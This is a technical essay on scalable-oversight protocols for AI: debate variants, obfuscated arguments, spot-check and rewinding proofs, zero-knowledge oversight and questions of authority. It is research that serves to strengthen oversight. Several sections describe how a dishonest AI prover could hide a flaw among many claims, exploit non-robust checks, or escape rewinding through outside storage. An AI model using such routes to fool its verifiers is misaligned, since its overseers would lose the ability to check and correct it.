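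Keeping honesty computationally feasible limits debate to a smaller class of problems, because a person with enough time must in principle be able to check Alice's entire record step by step. Brown-Cohen and his coauthors also let Alice propose a solution with a written justification, so the instructions only have to explain how to check the justification rather than how to solve the problem. This partly extends debate to tasks that nobody knows how to do, such as finding a good strategy for a company, as long as people would recognize a sound justification if they had time to go through it.

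### When people disagree

So far we have assumed that the lawyer gives one fixed answer to each question. In reality, lawyers may disagree, and the same lawyer may answer differently on another day. Irving and colleagues had already seen that randomness causes problems. If Alice chooses the outcome of each random step, she can report that 100 coin tosses all came up heads. Each toss is plausible, but a fair coin would produce 100 heads in a row only about once in 10^30 attempts.

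The 2023 protocol deals with this by having Alice commit to probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants a review of studies on caffeine and learning, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of opinion. At each such step:

1. Alice states the probability that a human would say yes. For one study, she might say that there is a 3/4 chance a person would see a clear flaw.
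2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's. They add the two and keep the part after the decimal point. The sum is random as long as one of them is honest.
3. If the result is at most 3/4, the record says "flawed". Otherwise it says "not flawed". The computation continues from there.
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks that 3/4 is wrong. The judge then asks many people about this one study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

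If Bob never objects, the judge accepts whatever the record gives as the final answer.

The judge can measure people's opinions only approximately, so Alice can get away with small errors at every step, and over a long computation these might add up. The theorem therefore needs a limit on how much they matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a computation M K-Lipschitz if, for any other set of opinion probabilities O′,

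|Pr[M says yes with O] − Pr[M says yes with O′]| < K · (the largest difference between O and O′ on any one question).

With K = 2, for example, changing every probability by at most 0.01 changes the chance of a yes by less than 0.02.

K is large for the contract. If every passage is certain to be approved, so is the contract. If each passage instead has a 99.9 percent chance, the lawyer approves all 1,024 of them only about 36 percent of the time. Changing each passage's chance of approval by 0.001 therefore changes the contract's by about 0.64, so K is at least 640. The number of human opinions the judge needs grows with K², and the theorem saves work only if K is small compared with the square root of the number of steps.

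The developer can reduce K by changing the instructions. Suppose the instructions call for the majority view of 101 lawyers on each passage, and at least 90 percent of lawyers agree about every passage. An occasional odd opinion then makes almost no difference, and K falls below 4. The debaters have to predict 101 times as many opinions, but they still dispute only one passage. Passages that divide lawyers evenly would remain a problem.

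Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires the judge to collect about 20 million opinions on the disputed step. That number is "constant" in the theorem's sense, meaning that it doesn't depend on the length of the computation, but collecting that many opinions would be far more work than reading a contract. A machine-checked version of the proof, in the code package *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, uses different constants. The theorem is much more useful for understanding what makes the judge's work grow than for estimating how much work a debate would take.

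### Twenty bits

Two 2026 papers study how little a judge can read and still reach the right verdict. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read to do so, counting both the input and the debaters' messages. It proves that this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length for every problem in PSPACE/poly, a class that extends PSPACE by allowing the judge a limited amount of extra information for each input length.

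The proof applies cross-examination to the judge. Suppose that the judge would normally read an entire debate and process it with a program made of m simple logical operations. Alice carries out the program herself and writes down the result of every operation. Bob names one operation that he says she got wrong. The judge reads its number, which takes log₂ m bits, and then three bits of Alice's record, namely the result of that operation and its two inputs. The total is

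log₂ m + 3.

A judging program with a million operations requires the judge to read 23 bits, and one with a trillion requires 43. The paper mentions about 20 queries for an input of a million bits. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, no judge can decide it with fewer, because a judge who reads only 19 bits has at most 2^19 places to look, about half a million. Choosing the bits at random lowers this minimum by at most a few. A complicated judging program requires more queries.

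Nearly all of these bits give the address of the disputed operation. The judge uses the address to find the operation, then checks something as simple as "1 and 0 gives 0". This takes very little work, but it isn't what people do when they evaluate a contract or a research plan. The proof also again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues leave open how the count would change if some of the judge's questions went to a human.

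### Letting Bob guess

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weaker Bob, who understands how Alice's argument fits together but can't tell which part is false. Its example is a claim that holds if most of the 99 papers in a field support it. Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than 1 in 4 chance of picking one she lied about.

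If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single lie changes the result, and a random pick finds it with probability 1/50. The protocol doesn't let Alice rely on such a narrow margin. Li and colleagues measure the risk with fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50, each gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. If Bob picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, he finds an error with probability at least 1/ρ.

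The debate then goes as follows.

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true.
2. Bob calculates ρ. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random according to the weights, and Alice has to split that one in the same way.
4. After d levels, the human judges the single subclaim that remains.

One run over d levels catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, three levels produce 970,299 statements at the bottom. With a limit of ρ = 4, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so 293 runs catch it with 99 percent probability, and the human judges at most 293 of those statements.

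Li and colleagues think it natural to forbid sensitive arguments, because a conclusion that rests on many fuzzy judgments and fails if any of them is wrong deserves suspicion. This is sensible for a literature review but less convincing for contracts, where a single error can decide the matter. Brown-Cohen and his coauthors cite companies and governments that lost millions to misplaced commas. The claim "The lawyer approves every passage" has a sensitivity of 1,024, so under a sensitivity limit of 4, Alice would lose even if the contract were perfect.

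### The human's share of the work

Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is close to the best possible for each individual problem. If every statement at the bottom is a separate question and every level has sensitivity at least ρ, then any method that is right with probability at least 1 − ε must ask at least (1 − 2ε)·ρ^d questions about human judgments. For the three-level example with ρ = 4 and an error of 1 percent, the minimum is 63 questions.

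This lower bound counts all the questions that Bob and the judge ask between them, so it is consistent with the doubly-efficient protocol, in which the human answers only one question. In that protocol, Bob asks nearly all the questions by predicting what the human would say, using knowledge he acquired in training. For the contract, the lower bound is 1,004 questions at an error of 1 percent, but the lawyer needs to answer only one of them if Bob can predict her opinion of the rest.

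This is a saving only if Bob's predictions are accurate enough. The doubly-efficient theorems assume that debaters can simulate human judgment very accurately on any question, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems. If Bob misjudges what the lawyer would say about passage 612, he won't object to it, and she will never see it.

"Few queries" also refers to a single debate, and training a model might take many thousands of debates. Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the judge's verdicts, so that people would judge only some of the debates. In the arrangement that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe for a system already in use, Alice and Bob still debate each new question, but no person takes part, and the user relies on Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

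## What if the honest prover cannot expose the lie, or no prover is honest?

Doubly-efficient debate works if Bob can name the step where Alice went wrong. Sometimes he knows her conclusion is false but can't tell which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after running debates between people, but had no fix for it. Researchers have since tried changing what Bob has to do, and also doing without an honest opponent.

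### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The debaters argued over physics problems, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judges could follow an argument but were unlikely to solve the problem themselves. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and miss at least one easy physics question. In each round the debaters made claims and objections, and the debate then moved on to a single disputed claim. The researchers had already changed the rules to stop dishonest debaters from dodging questions or shifting the meaning of their words, but these debaters could still build arguments whose flaw was too hard to find.

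Alice can use formal logic to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement S that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims both "S is true" and "if S is true, then F is true". Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, the first if S is false and the second if S is true. Neither debater knows whether S is true, so Bob doesn't know which claim to attack. Alice can split each claim again in the same way, using a new statement each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and Bob can do no better than guess.

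Barnes and Christiano also give an example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. Bob says it has factors. He runs a standard test that can quickly show a number isn't prime without finding its factors, and he supplies a proof that the test is reliable. Alice says the number is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of Alice's two claims about X is false. If he could reliably say which, he could repeat the process on smaller and smaller ranges and factor the number.

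Alice can likewise complain that a step in Bob's proof is wrong but that she can't say which, so the judge hears the same objection to both arguments. Any step the judge checks in Bob's proof will be right, and any step the judge checks in Alice's will almost certainly be right too.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat a judge, since Bob could explain that checking his proof is much easier than factoring. In the physics debates, they found no such difference to help a judge tell honest arguments from dishonest ones. Honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps being right. Two honest arguments that they had written out less than halfway already had about 30 claims each, and the largest disagreement over any final claim was 100 percent against 96 percent. A judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater on such a claim.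 An expert may find an argument suspicious because it sets up the problem awkwardly, but a judge who hasn't solved many physics problems has no reason to trust that impression.

The evidence is a set of worked examples rather than a measured failure rate, and the researchers hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. But the logic behind the examples doesn't depend on physics, so there is little reason to expect the problem to be limited to physics.

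Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to search, or if it would take many flaws to make it fail. In complexity terms, limiting the debaters to polynomial time reduces what debate can decide from PSPACE (or NEXP with cross-examination) to MA, which is NP with a verifier that may toss coins. A debater could then write out the whole argument for a checker, so debate would add little.

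### Limits on what the debaters know

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out every step in a form that a person could judge, but that record may be impossibly long. A model might answer a question immediately using patterns learned from all of its training data, even though a justification that people could follow would be as long as that data.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up to the work on doubly-efficient debate, models this situation with two oracles, one representing human judgment and the other the debaters' heuristics. Each can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The debaters' oracle gives every yes-or-no answer the human oracle gives, plus others, and any of its answers can be expanded into a longer series of steps that a person could judge.

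Suppose a computation makes 1,000 queries to the debaters' oracle, and each answer expands into 1,000 steps small enough for a human to judge. Writing everything out takes a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes only the 1,000 answers, and Bob picks one he says is wrong. Alice expands that one, which brings her total to 2,000 steps instead of a million. Bob then picks one of the new steps for the human to judge.

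This works if the debaters' oracle can answer their questions. If it replies "I don't know" to all 1,000, Alice can make up the answers, one of them false, and Bob can't tell which to challenge, so he again has to check a million steps. The model with only a human oracle doesn't cover this case, because its debaters can always find out what a person would say about a step.

One proposed remedy is for Bob to test whether Alice can know what she claims to know. If she says that RSA-2048 has no factor in a certain range, Bob can multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. He knows the factors, so he can tell if the copy is bluffing. If the copy admits that it doesn't know, Alice's claim about RSA-2048 looks doubtful.

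But Bob can't always make up a similar question with a known answer. A cryptographic hash function scrambles any input into a random-looking output. If the question is "Which input gives this output?", Bob can make a solved example by choosing an input and scrambling it. If the question is how to extend a given text so that the output starts with a long run of zeros, as in Bitcoin mining, he can't make a solved example without a lot of computation. Even when he has a solved example, the judge needs to know that it is about as hard as the disputed question.

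### Estimating instead of pointing

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a debate in which Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Bob doesn't have to find the error. Instead, Alice has to find an estimate that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater can locate the error, she can't do this reliably.

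Bob can reject a conclusion without knowing where the flaw is. Suppose Alice divides the numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048 into four ranges and claims of each that it contains no prime factor. Bob knows that exactly one of them does. He gives the first claim a 3/4 chance of being true, the second a 2/3 chance if the first is true, and the third a 1/2 chance if the first two are true. If the first three are all true, the fourth must be false, so its chance is 0. The product of the four probabilities is therefore 0, and Bob rejects Alice's conclusion that no range contains a factor, though he doesn't know which one does.

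At the start, Alice gives an answer and Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true. Alice earns a small payment with the probability that Bob's estimate gives her answer. Each round then goes as follows.

1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates each subclaim, taking the earlier ones into account.
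3. If his new estimates imply a different probability for the current claim than the one he gave before, Alice gains in proportion to the difference if she named the right direction, and loses if she named the wrong one. If she said "about right", nothing changes hands.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate continues with that one.

In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim and the protocol compares the verdict with Bob's estimate. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

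The stakes rise steeply each round to stop Bob from lying. If he understates the probability of a true claim, he has to keep understating the probabilities of its subclaims to stay consistent. Eventually he must either give an honest probability or have the human judge his claim. If Alice has been honest, she then earns more than she lost in all the earlier rounds combined.

A dishonest Alice gains little if she can't find the flaw either. In a simplified example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one of q subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false. Alice will most likely pick a true one, so Bob's error is only 1/q. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, the error falls to 1/q². With ten subclaims, the error is 0.1 and then 0.01.

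### What the theorem guarantees

Completeness guarantees that an honest Alice can secure a minimum payoff against any Bob, provided she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument meets a stability condition. Soundness guarantees that for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob can keep her average payoff close to a level that falls as she gives more wrong answers. This Bob needs only a bounded multiple of Alice's computing power, and the soundness guarantee requires neither stability nor knowledge of the subclaims.

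Suppose training leads Alice to nearly the best strategy available to her, given that Bob will respond nearly as well as he can. If the two completeness conditions hold for almost all questions, the two results above imply that she answers correctly with probability above 1 − 4ε, where ε is a number from the stability condition. For ε = 0.01, that probability is above 96 percent.

An interactive proof limits the error on every claim, but prover-estimator debate limits only the average error over many questions, and only if training has produced a good enough estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such an estimator exists, but they can't run the procedure that constructs it because each step requires the right answers.

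Bob might also have to be enormous. The bound on his size grows with 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. If the full human-readable argument has length n^c for a question of length n, the theorem uses a q of about c·(8/ε)^c. For ε = 0.1 and c = 2, and with the theorem's unspecified constants set to 1, q is 12,800 and 2^(2q) has more than 7,000 digits. This counts as a constant in the theorem because it doesn't grow with n. A much smaller Bob may be good enough in practice, since such bounds are often loose, but experiments would have to show that.

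### Stability and Barnes's objection

An argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε. The main theorem in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) uses ρ = 1/2, so errors must halve at each level. The paper gives the intuition that someone who is 90 percent confident in each subclaim should be about 95 percent confident in the conclusion.

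A conclusion that holds whenever at least two of its three subclaims are true passes this test. If each subclaim drops from certainty to 90 percent, the conclusion is 97.2 percent likely. A conclusion that needs both of its two subclaims to be true fails, because the same drop makes it only 81 percent likely.

Without stability, Bob could spread a large lie over many small ones. Suppose the contract is perfect, but Bob gives each passage a 99.9 percent chance of the lawyer's approval. His estimates again imply only about a 36 percent chance for the whole contract. He is badly wrong about the contract but off by only 0.1 percentage points on each passage, so Alice can hardly earn anything by challenging him.

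Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to make an argument stable by backing each human judgment with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote, but the protocol does not check that the evidence is independent. Ten studies that reuse the same faulty data would count as ten pieces of evidence and could together support a false conclusion. If a developer obtains stability this way, both the safety and the usefulness of the protocol depend on the evidence being independent.

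In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. She read the condition as ruling out any argument in which errors can add up, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. She had always regarded obfuscation as a problem of completeness, because a judge can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might hide a flaw, but would then ignore many honest arguments too.

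Irving agreed with her first comment and said his group wanted more experiments with people, as well as datasets designed to expose obfuscated arguments. Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving on debate, thought the result should matter to people who hadn't realized that only completeness was at stake. He considered it a priority to find out how often stable arguments exist. Barnes had also acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

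Her objection is correct for the contract and for long proofs. The new protocol, prover-estimator debate, is still an improvement for an overseer who would rather go without an answer than accept a false one. In the physics debates a liar could win by hiding a flaw, whereas in the new protocol an honest Alice loses when her true conclusion depends on too many steps.

Irving acknowledged another limit when a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. The proof assumes that both can use the same heuristics, as two copies of one model can. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to avoid the flaw in ways that Bob can't anticipate.

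### Spot checks on a single prover

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that an overseer may have no reason to assume either condition holds. They return to a single untrusted prover. No method can efficiently verify every computation that consults an oracle with such a prover, so they consider only robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

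Suppose a prover claims that most of 10,000 studies support a conclusion, and deciding what a study supports takes human judgment. The verifier demands a list of answers with at least 5,500 marked "yes". If no more than 5,000 studies really support the conclusion, at least 500 of the answers are false, or 5 percent. A person who checks one answer at random misses the false ones with probability at most 0.95. The chance that 60 random checks all miss is at most

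0.95^60 ≈ 0.046.

With 270 checks, the chance is less than one in a million. The numbers would be the same for 10 million studies. But the verifier also rejects the claim when 5,200 studies support it, even though the claim is then true.

Spot checks work only if the prover can't change its list after learning which answers the human will check. Otherwise it could tell the truth about those 60 and lie about the rest. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, the prover first sends a short digest of the list, made with a cryptographic hash function. It can't feasibly change the list later without changing the digest. It then proves that a list with this digest leads to the claimed conclusion, and the verifier checks random entries against the human's answers. Cryptographers call this kind of protocol an argument because it is secure only against provers that run in polynomial time.

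Another of their protocols is secure even against provers with unlimited computing power. It uses interactive proofs of proximity, in which the verifier reads a small part of a long text and rejects if the text is far from every valid one. When some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones, a prover might switch between several lists of questions and answers that all pass as nearly valid. To prevent this, the prover must send checksums of its list at the start. The verifier's running time grows with the size and depth of the computation, and the number of human judgments grows with the number of layers of questions.

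### Rewinding the prover

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) found a more efficient way to make the prover keep to its list. If the prover is an AI model running on a machine the verifier controls, the verifier can save the model's state and restore it later.

The prover works out its answers but doesn't send them. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks for one entry, restores the state and asks for another. The prover never remembers the other questions, so its replies can't depend on them and are as fixed as if it had written them all down in advance. Cross-examination in debate relies on the same idea when Bob questions a separate copy of Alice.

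Guan and colleagues prove that a single run of their basic protocol accepts a false output with probability at most 1/3. This bound is the sum of the bounds on three ways the verifier could be fooled. The prover could pass off an invalid record of the computation as valid (probability at most 1/12), it could have a valid record but misreport the entries the verifier asks for (at most 1/12), or the random checks could all miss the false answers (at most 1/6). For a robustness of 0.05, the verifier needs 36 checks to keep that last probability within 1/6.

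The verifier can reduce an error of 1/3 by repeating the protocol, each time returning the prover to its initial state and making new random choices, and accepting only if every run succeeds. After 13 runs the error is below one in a million. An honest prover still passes every run.

Guan and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits. Their oracle was the small classifier that had served as the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. The computation ran this classifier on many random six-pixel views of the same image, from 256 to about 67 million, and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a given digit. The prover had to prove the result of the vote.

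The verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries at every size. A single run achieved an error of 2^−40, about one in a trillion, because the implementation used stricter settings than the basic protocol. So few queries were enough because the votes were robust. The researchers had chosen 50 images on which the vote was correct and not too close, and about 30 percent of the answers could change without changing any outcome. If only 5 percent could change, the same error would take about 555 queries. The reported runs had honest provers, so the experiment measures how much work checking takes but doesn't test the protection against cheating, which rests on the proof.

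At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth of the time needed to compute the vote directly, and the prover took about 60 times as long. Below a few million views, the verifier was slower than direct computation. The comparison is unfavorable to the protocol because the oracle's answers were already in a table. If each query meant asking a person, the number of queries would matter far more.

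The proof fails if a cheating prover has storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. A model that can write to an outside file could note which entries the verifier has already asked about and adapt its later answers. So the verifier has to restore everything the prover can read from, including files, tools and other models it can contact. A developer who tests a model on an isolated machine may be able to do this, but a customer who uses the model over the internet has to trust the company to do it.

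### What robustness leaves out

Some of the most dangerous lies are small. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted state laws in which a few key phrases gave him great power. The legislators voted for these laws without noticing the phrases. A lawyer who reads a few clauses at random would probably miss such a phrase, just as she would miss a single bad passage in the contract. An equally skilled opponent could point to it, so debate is the better choice for such a bill if an honest opponent is available.

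Chen and colleagues suggest using redundancy to make computations robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This guards against occasional mistakes, but it doesn't help with a contract in which every passage has to be right. Suppose 101 lawyers would judge each of the 1,024 passages, and all would reject the same one. The prover can make that passage look acceptable by falsifying only 51 of the 103,424 opinions. To catch the lie with 95 percent probability, the verifier would have to collect about 5,900 opinions, even though a single lawyer could find the bad passage by reading all 1,024.

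Stability and robustness exclude similar cases, but misjudging them has different consequences. In prover-estimator debate, an honest Alice with an unstable argument may lose, but lying still gains her nothing. In the single-prover protocols, soundness depends on robustness, so a verifier who wrongly believes that a computation is robust may accept a false result. The verifier can guard against this in a vote by requiring a margin, as with the 10,000 studies, but for a more complicated judgment it needs some other reason to think that a few false answers wouldn't change the outcome.

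In the table below, ε in the single-prover rows is the fraction of answers that can change without affecting the output, and d is the number of layers of questions that depend on earlier answers. Counts of human judgments leave out constants and slowly growing factors.

| Protocol | Assumptions | Guarantee | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate with fixed human answers | People can judge every step; the honest debater can afford to work through the full record and predict human answers | The debater who is right can win | At most 1 per debate |
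| Prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Bob shares Alice's heuristics and responds well to her strategy; an honest Alice has a stable argument and knows the answers to her subclaims | Wrong answers lower Alice's average payoff; at equilibrium she is right with probability above 1 − 4ε, where ε is the stability parameter | 1 per debate |
| Spot checks with a hashed list, Chen and colleagues | The computation is robust; the prover can't break the cryptography | A prover with limited computing power rarely gets a false output accepted | About 1/ε |
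| Spot checks without cryptography, Chen and colleagues | The computation is robust | No prover gets a false output accepted except with small probability | About d/ε |
| Proof for a polynomial oracle, Chen and colleagues | The oracle is a low-degree polynomial, which human judgment is not; the prover can't break the cryptography | A prover with limited computing power rarely gets a false output accepted | None; 1 oracle query |
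| Rewindable proof, Guan and colleagues | The computation is robust; the verifier can restore everything the prover remembers | No prover that the verifier can rewind gets a false output accepted with probability above 1/3 per run, and repetition lowers this | About 1/ε per run |

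## If the guarantee held exactly, would the verdict be the verifier's own?

Suppose every assumption in the table holds and no prover ever gets a false claim accepted. A developer asks whether the lawyer would approve all 1,024 passages of a contract. Two debaters argue, the lawyer reads only passage 612, and the protocol accepts. The verdict is correct, because she would have approved every passage if she had read them all. But she didn't choose the contract, she didn't decide that a contract is good whenever each of its passages is good, and the developer might have used the contract even if the protocol had rejected it.

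Being right is different from having the right to decide. A football referee's offside call stands even if the replay shows that it was wrong, while a viewer at home can be right about every call and decide none of them. Soundness makes the verifier right when it accepts. Whether its verdict also has authority depends on three other things:

- Settlement: the verdict determines what happens. If the protocol rejects the contract, nobody signs it.
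- Standard: the verdict applies the verifier's own idea of a good contract.
- Question: the verifier chose what to ask, such as whether the contract protects the client as well as whether each passage is acceptable.

### The case for authority

A verifier that accepts a claim in an interactive proof isn't deferring to the prover as a patient defers to a doctor. The patient usually relies on the doctor's training and honesty, but the verifier doesn't rely on the prover's, because soundness holds for every prover.

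The verifier can also refuse any claim that fails its checks, however long the prover keeps arguing.

In the oracle model, human judgment defines the right answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a claim as true if the written instructions, M, lead to a yes when the human oracle, O, answers the questions they contain. A prover that knows more about contracts than the lawyer gains nothing by substituting its own opinion for hers, because the claim is about what she would say. If she changed her mind about liability clauses, the right answer would change too, and the prover would have to argue for the new one.

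This authority is substantial but less complete than it looks, because O can also include search results, sensor readings and the output of other software, and the right answer then depends on those too.

### Who writes the program

The human supplies answers, but M determines which questions to ask and how to combine the answers into a verdict. Suppose three arbitrators must decide whether a company owes damages. It does if a clause was binding and the company broke it. Anna thinks both are true. Ben thinks the clause was binding but the company kept to it. Clara thinks the company broke the clause but the clause was never binding.

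One program takes a majority vote on each question. The arbitrators find by two to one that the clause was binding, and by two to one that the company broke it, so the company pays. Another program works out each arbitrator's conclusion and takes a majority vote on those. Only Anna would make the company pay, so the company doesn't pay. The six human answers are the same in both cases, so whoever chose the program determined whether the company pays. A perfectly sound protocol could verify the output of either program.

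In proposals for debate, M includes much more than a voting rule. In a post about systematic human error, the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team lists some of what M determines, including whether the debate uses counterarguments, when it consults a human and how the judges are trained. Training can change the judges' answers, so whoever writes M can influence the human judgments themselves as well as how the program combines them.

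M's author may also decide how much error to allow for. The post considers a debate in which Bob may overrule the human's answers to a small fraction ε of questions, so Alice wins only if her argument survives that many errors. A reader asked how anyone would choose ε. Someone replied with the suggestion of raising it until the protocol interfered with useful work, then lowering it a little, but admitted that this wasn't a great option. Under that method, the standard of proof would depend partly on how much somebody wanted the results.

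Judges apply statutes that they didn't write, and we still regard the verdicts as theirs. The comparison is fair if the human can read the program, object to it and have it changed. The lawyer could easily do this for the contract. She might notice that checking passages one at a time would miss a contradiction between them, such as passage 40 promising delivery in March and passage 900 promising it in May. She could ask for a program that also compares every pair of passages.

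There are 523,776 pairs of passages, far too many for the verifier to read, but in doubly-efficient debate Bob has to name the pair that conflicts, and she reads only those two passages. The theorem therefore lets her impose a stricter standard than she could apply herself. This is one of the best arguments that interactive proofs strengthen the verifier's authority. But she has to impose the standard before the protocol starts, because the guarantee doesn't cover a verifier who improvises.

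### Convinced without knowing why

A proof can convince a verifier without showing why the claim is true. Suppose someone draws a card from an ordinary deck, keeps it face down, and lays out 26 black cards from the rest of the deck. The hidden card must be red, but nobody watching knows which red card it is. Cryptographers call a protocol zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. Formally, a program given only the claim must be able to produce a record that looks just like the verifier's record of a real conversation.

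*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies whether this is possible when the claim depends on human judgment or some other oracle. In one example, an AI system reads an employee's medical records and concludes that she is fit to work at heights. Her employer wants to know that a physician's judgment supports this conclusion, but shouldn't see the records. In another, a company wants to prove to a possible partner that its AI-designed drug passes certain laboratory tests, while keeping the molecule's structure secret.

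They prove that no method works for all such computations, even if the verifier can spend as much time as the computation itself takes. The proof uses a table of random bits in which each row represents a possible molecule and each column a test, with 0 for a pass. With 20 tests and 2^20 molecules, about 37 percent of such tables contain no molecule that passes every test. The prover claims that some molecule passes every test and wants to keep secret which one it is.

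A cheating prover could pick a molecule at random, pretend that it passed every test, and otherwise behave like an honest prover. If the verifier never looks up any of that molecule's results, it sees exactly what it would see if the claim were true, so it accepts. A sound verifier therefore has to look up at least one of those results, and to do so it has to name the molecule, so it must have learned the secret. Chiesa and colleagues show that this rules out even a weaker kind of privacy, in which the verifier may learn something about the secret but not all of it.

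Debate has the same problem. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only Alice knows it, Bob and the judge can pool what they learn and act as a single verifier, so the same proof applies.

This impossibility is mildly reassuring for an overseer. In cases like the table, an AI system can't convince her of what she would conclude while hiding the thing she would be judging. But the theorem shows only that some computations are like this, and she can know which molecule passed the tests without knowing why it passed.

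Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around the impossibility. Suppose the physician digitally signs each of her answers. The prover keeps the signed answers and the medical records to itself and gives a zero-knowledge proof that together they support the conclusion. The employer's software can confirm that the signatures are valid without asking the physician anything, so the employer never sees the questions. This works for every computation that consults an oracle, and the verifier's work stays small. It requires only a standard cryptographic assumption and a signer who signs nothing but genuine answers and keeps the signing key private, with no need for an honest opponent or a robust computation.

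The employer can then be rightly convinced that the employee is fit to work at heights without judging anything. The standard is the physician's, and whoever decides which signing key to accept decides whose judgment counts. The theorem also assumes that the physician always gives the same answer to the same question. If she didn't, the prover could ask her twice and use the answer it preferred.

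The employer still decides whether the employee goes up the tower. People often act on conclusions they can't explain, such as the result of a blood test, and they keep the right to decide. Being convinced without knowing the reasons is enough to make a single decision, but it is much less useful for defending or revising that decision. An employer that doesn't know the reasons can't explain the decision to the employee, and if she starts taking a new medication next month, it can't tell whether the conclusion still holds.

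### Refusing and extracting

A verifier can reject a prover's claim but can't make the prover tell it anything. Suppose a developer asks an AI system a formal question, in PSPACE, about whether a program has a security flaw. A capable prover could give an interactive proof of the true answer, whether "yes" or "no", because a machine that can answer a question with limited memory can also answer the opposite question. The prover could also decline to prove either answer, and the developer would learn only that it hadn't given a proof.

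A verifier that can rewind the prover, as in the protocol from Guan and colleagues, has more power than this, because in some protocols rewinding can reveal what the prover is hiding. For the signed-answer protocol, a procedure called an extractor can rewind any prover that convinces the verifier and recover the hidden records by asking it different questions from the same point. Chiesa and colleagues need the extractor only for their security proof. An employer that deals with the system from outside couldn't use it, but an overseer who controls the machine could, and the zero-knowledge guarantee would then no longer keep the records secret.

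Even this works only on a prover that is trying to convince the verifier. A prover that replies to every message with an empty one gives the verifier nothing to extract, however often the verifier rewinds it.

A verifier can at least tell when it has no proof, and can then ask another prover or do without. How useful this is depends on what happens after a refusal. A developer who rejects a contract can pay the lawyer to write one, but a hospital that has come to depend on a system's advice may have no good alternative to accepting it. Soundness doesn't guarantee that the verifier has a good alternative, or that anyone will act on a rejection.

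### Formal and real authority

Someone can hold the right to decide and still control very little. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their example, shareholders have limited control over a company's board. The board may in turn follow its top executives, who often approve whatever the divisions propose.

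In their model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out at most one of several projects, which all look alike at first. Each project brings the boss some profit and the subordinate some private benefit, such as less work or better career prospects. Each of them would do very badly under at least one project, so neither wants to choose blindly. The boss has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder.

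If the boss is informed, she picks the project she likes best, which earns her a profit of B. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes the one he likes best. On average it earns her a fraction α of B, which is better than nothing, so she approves it. Before subtracting the cost of her own research, she can expect a profit of

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

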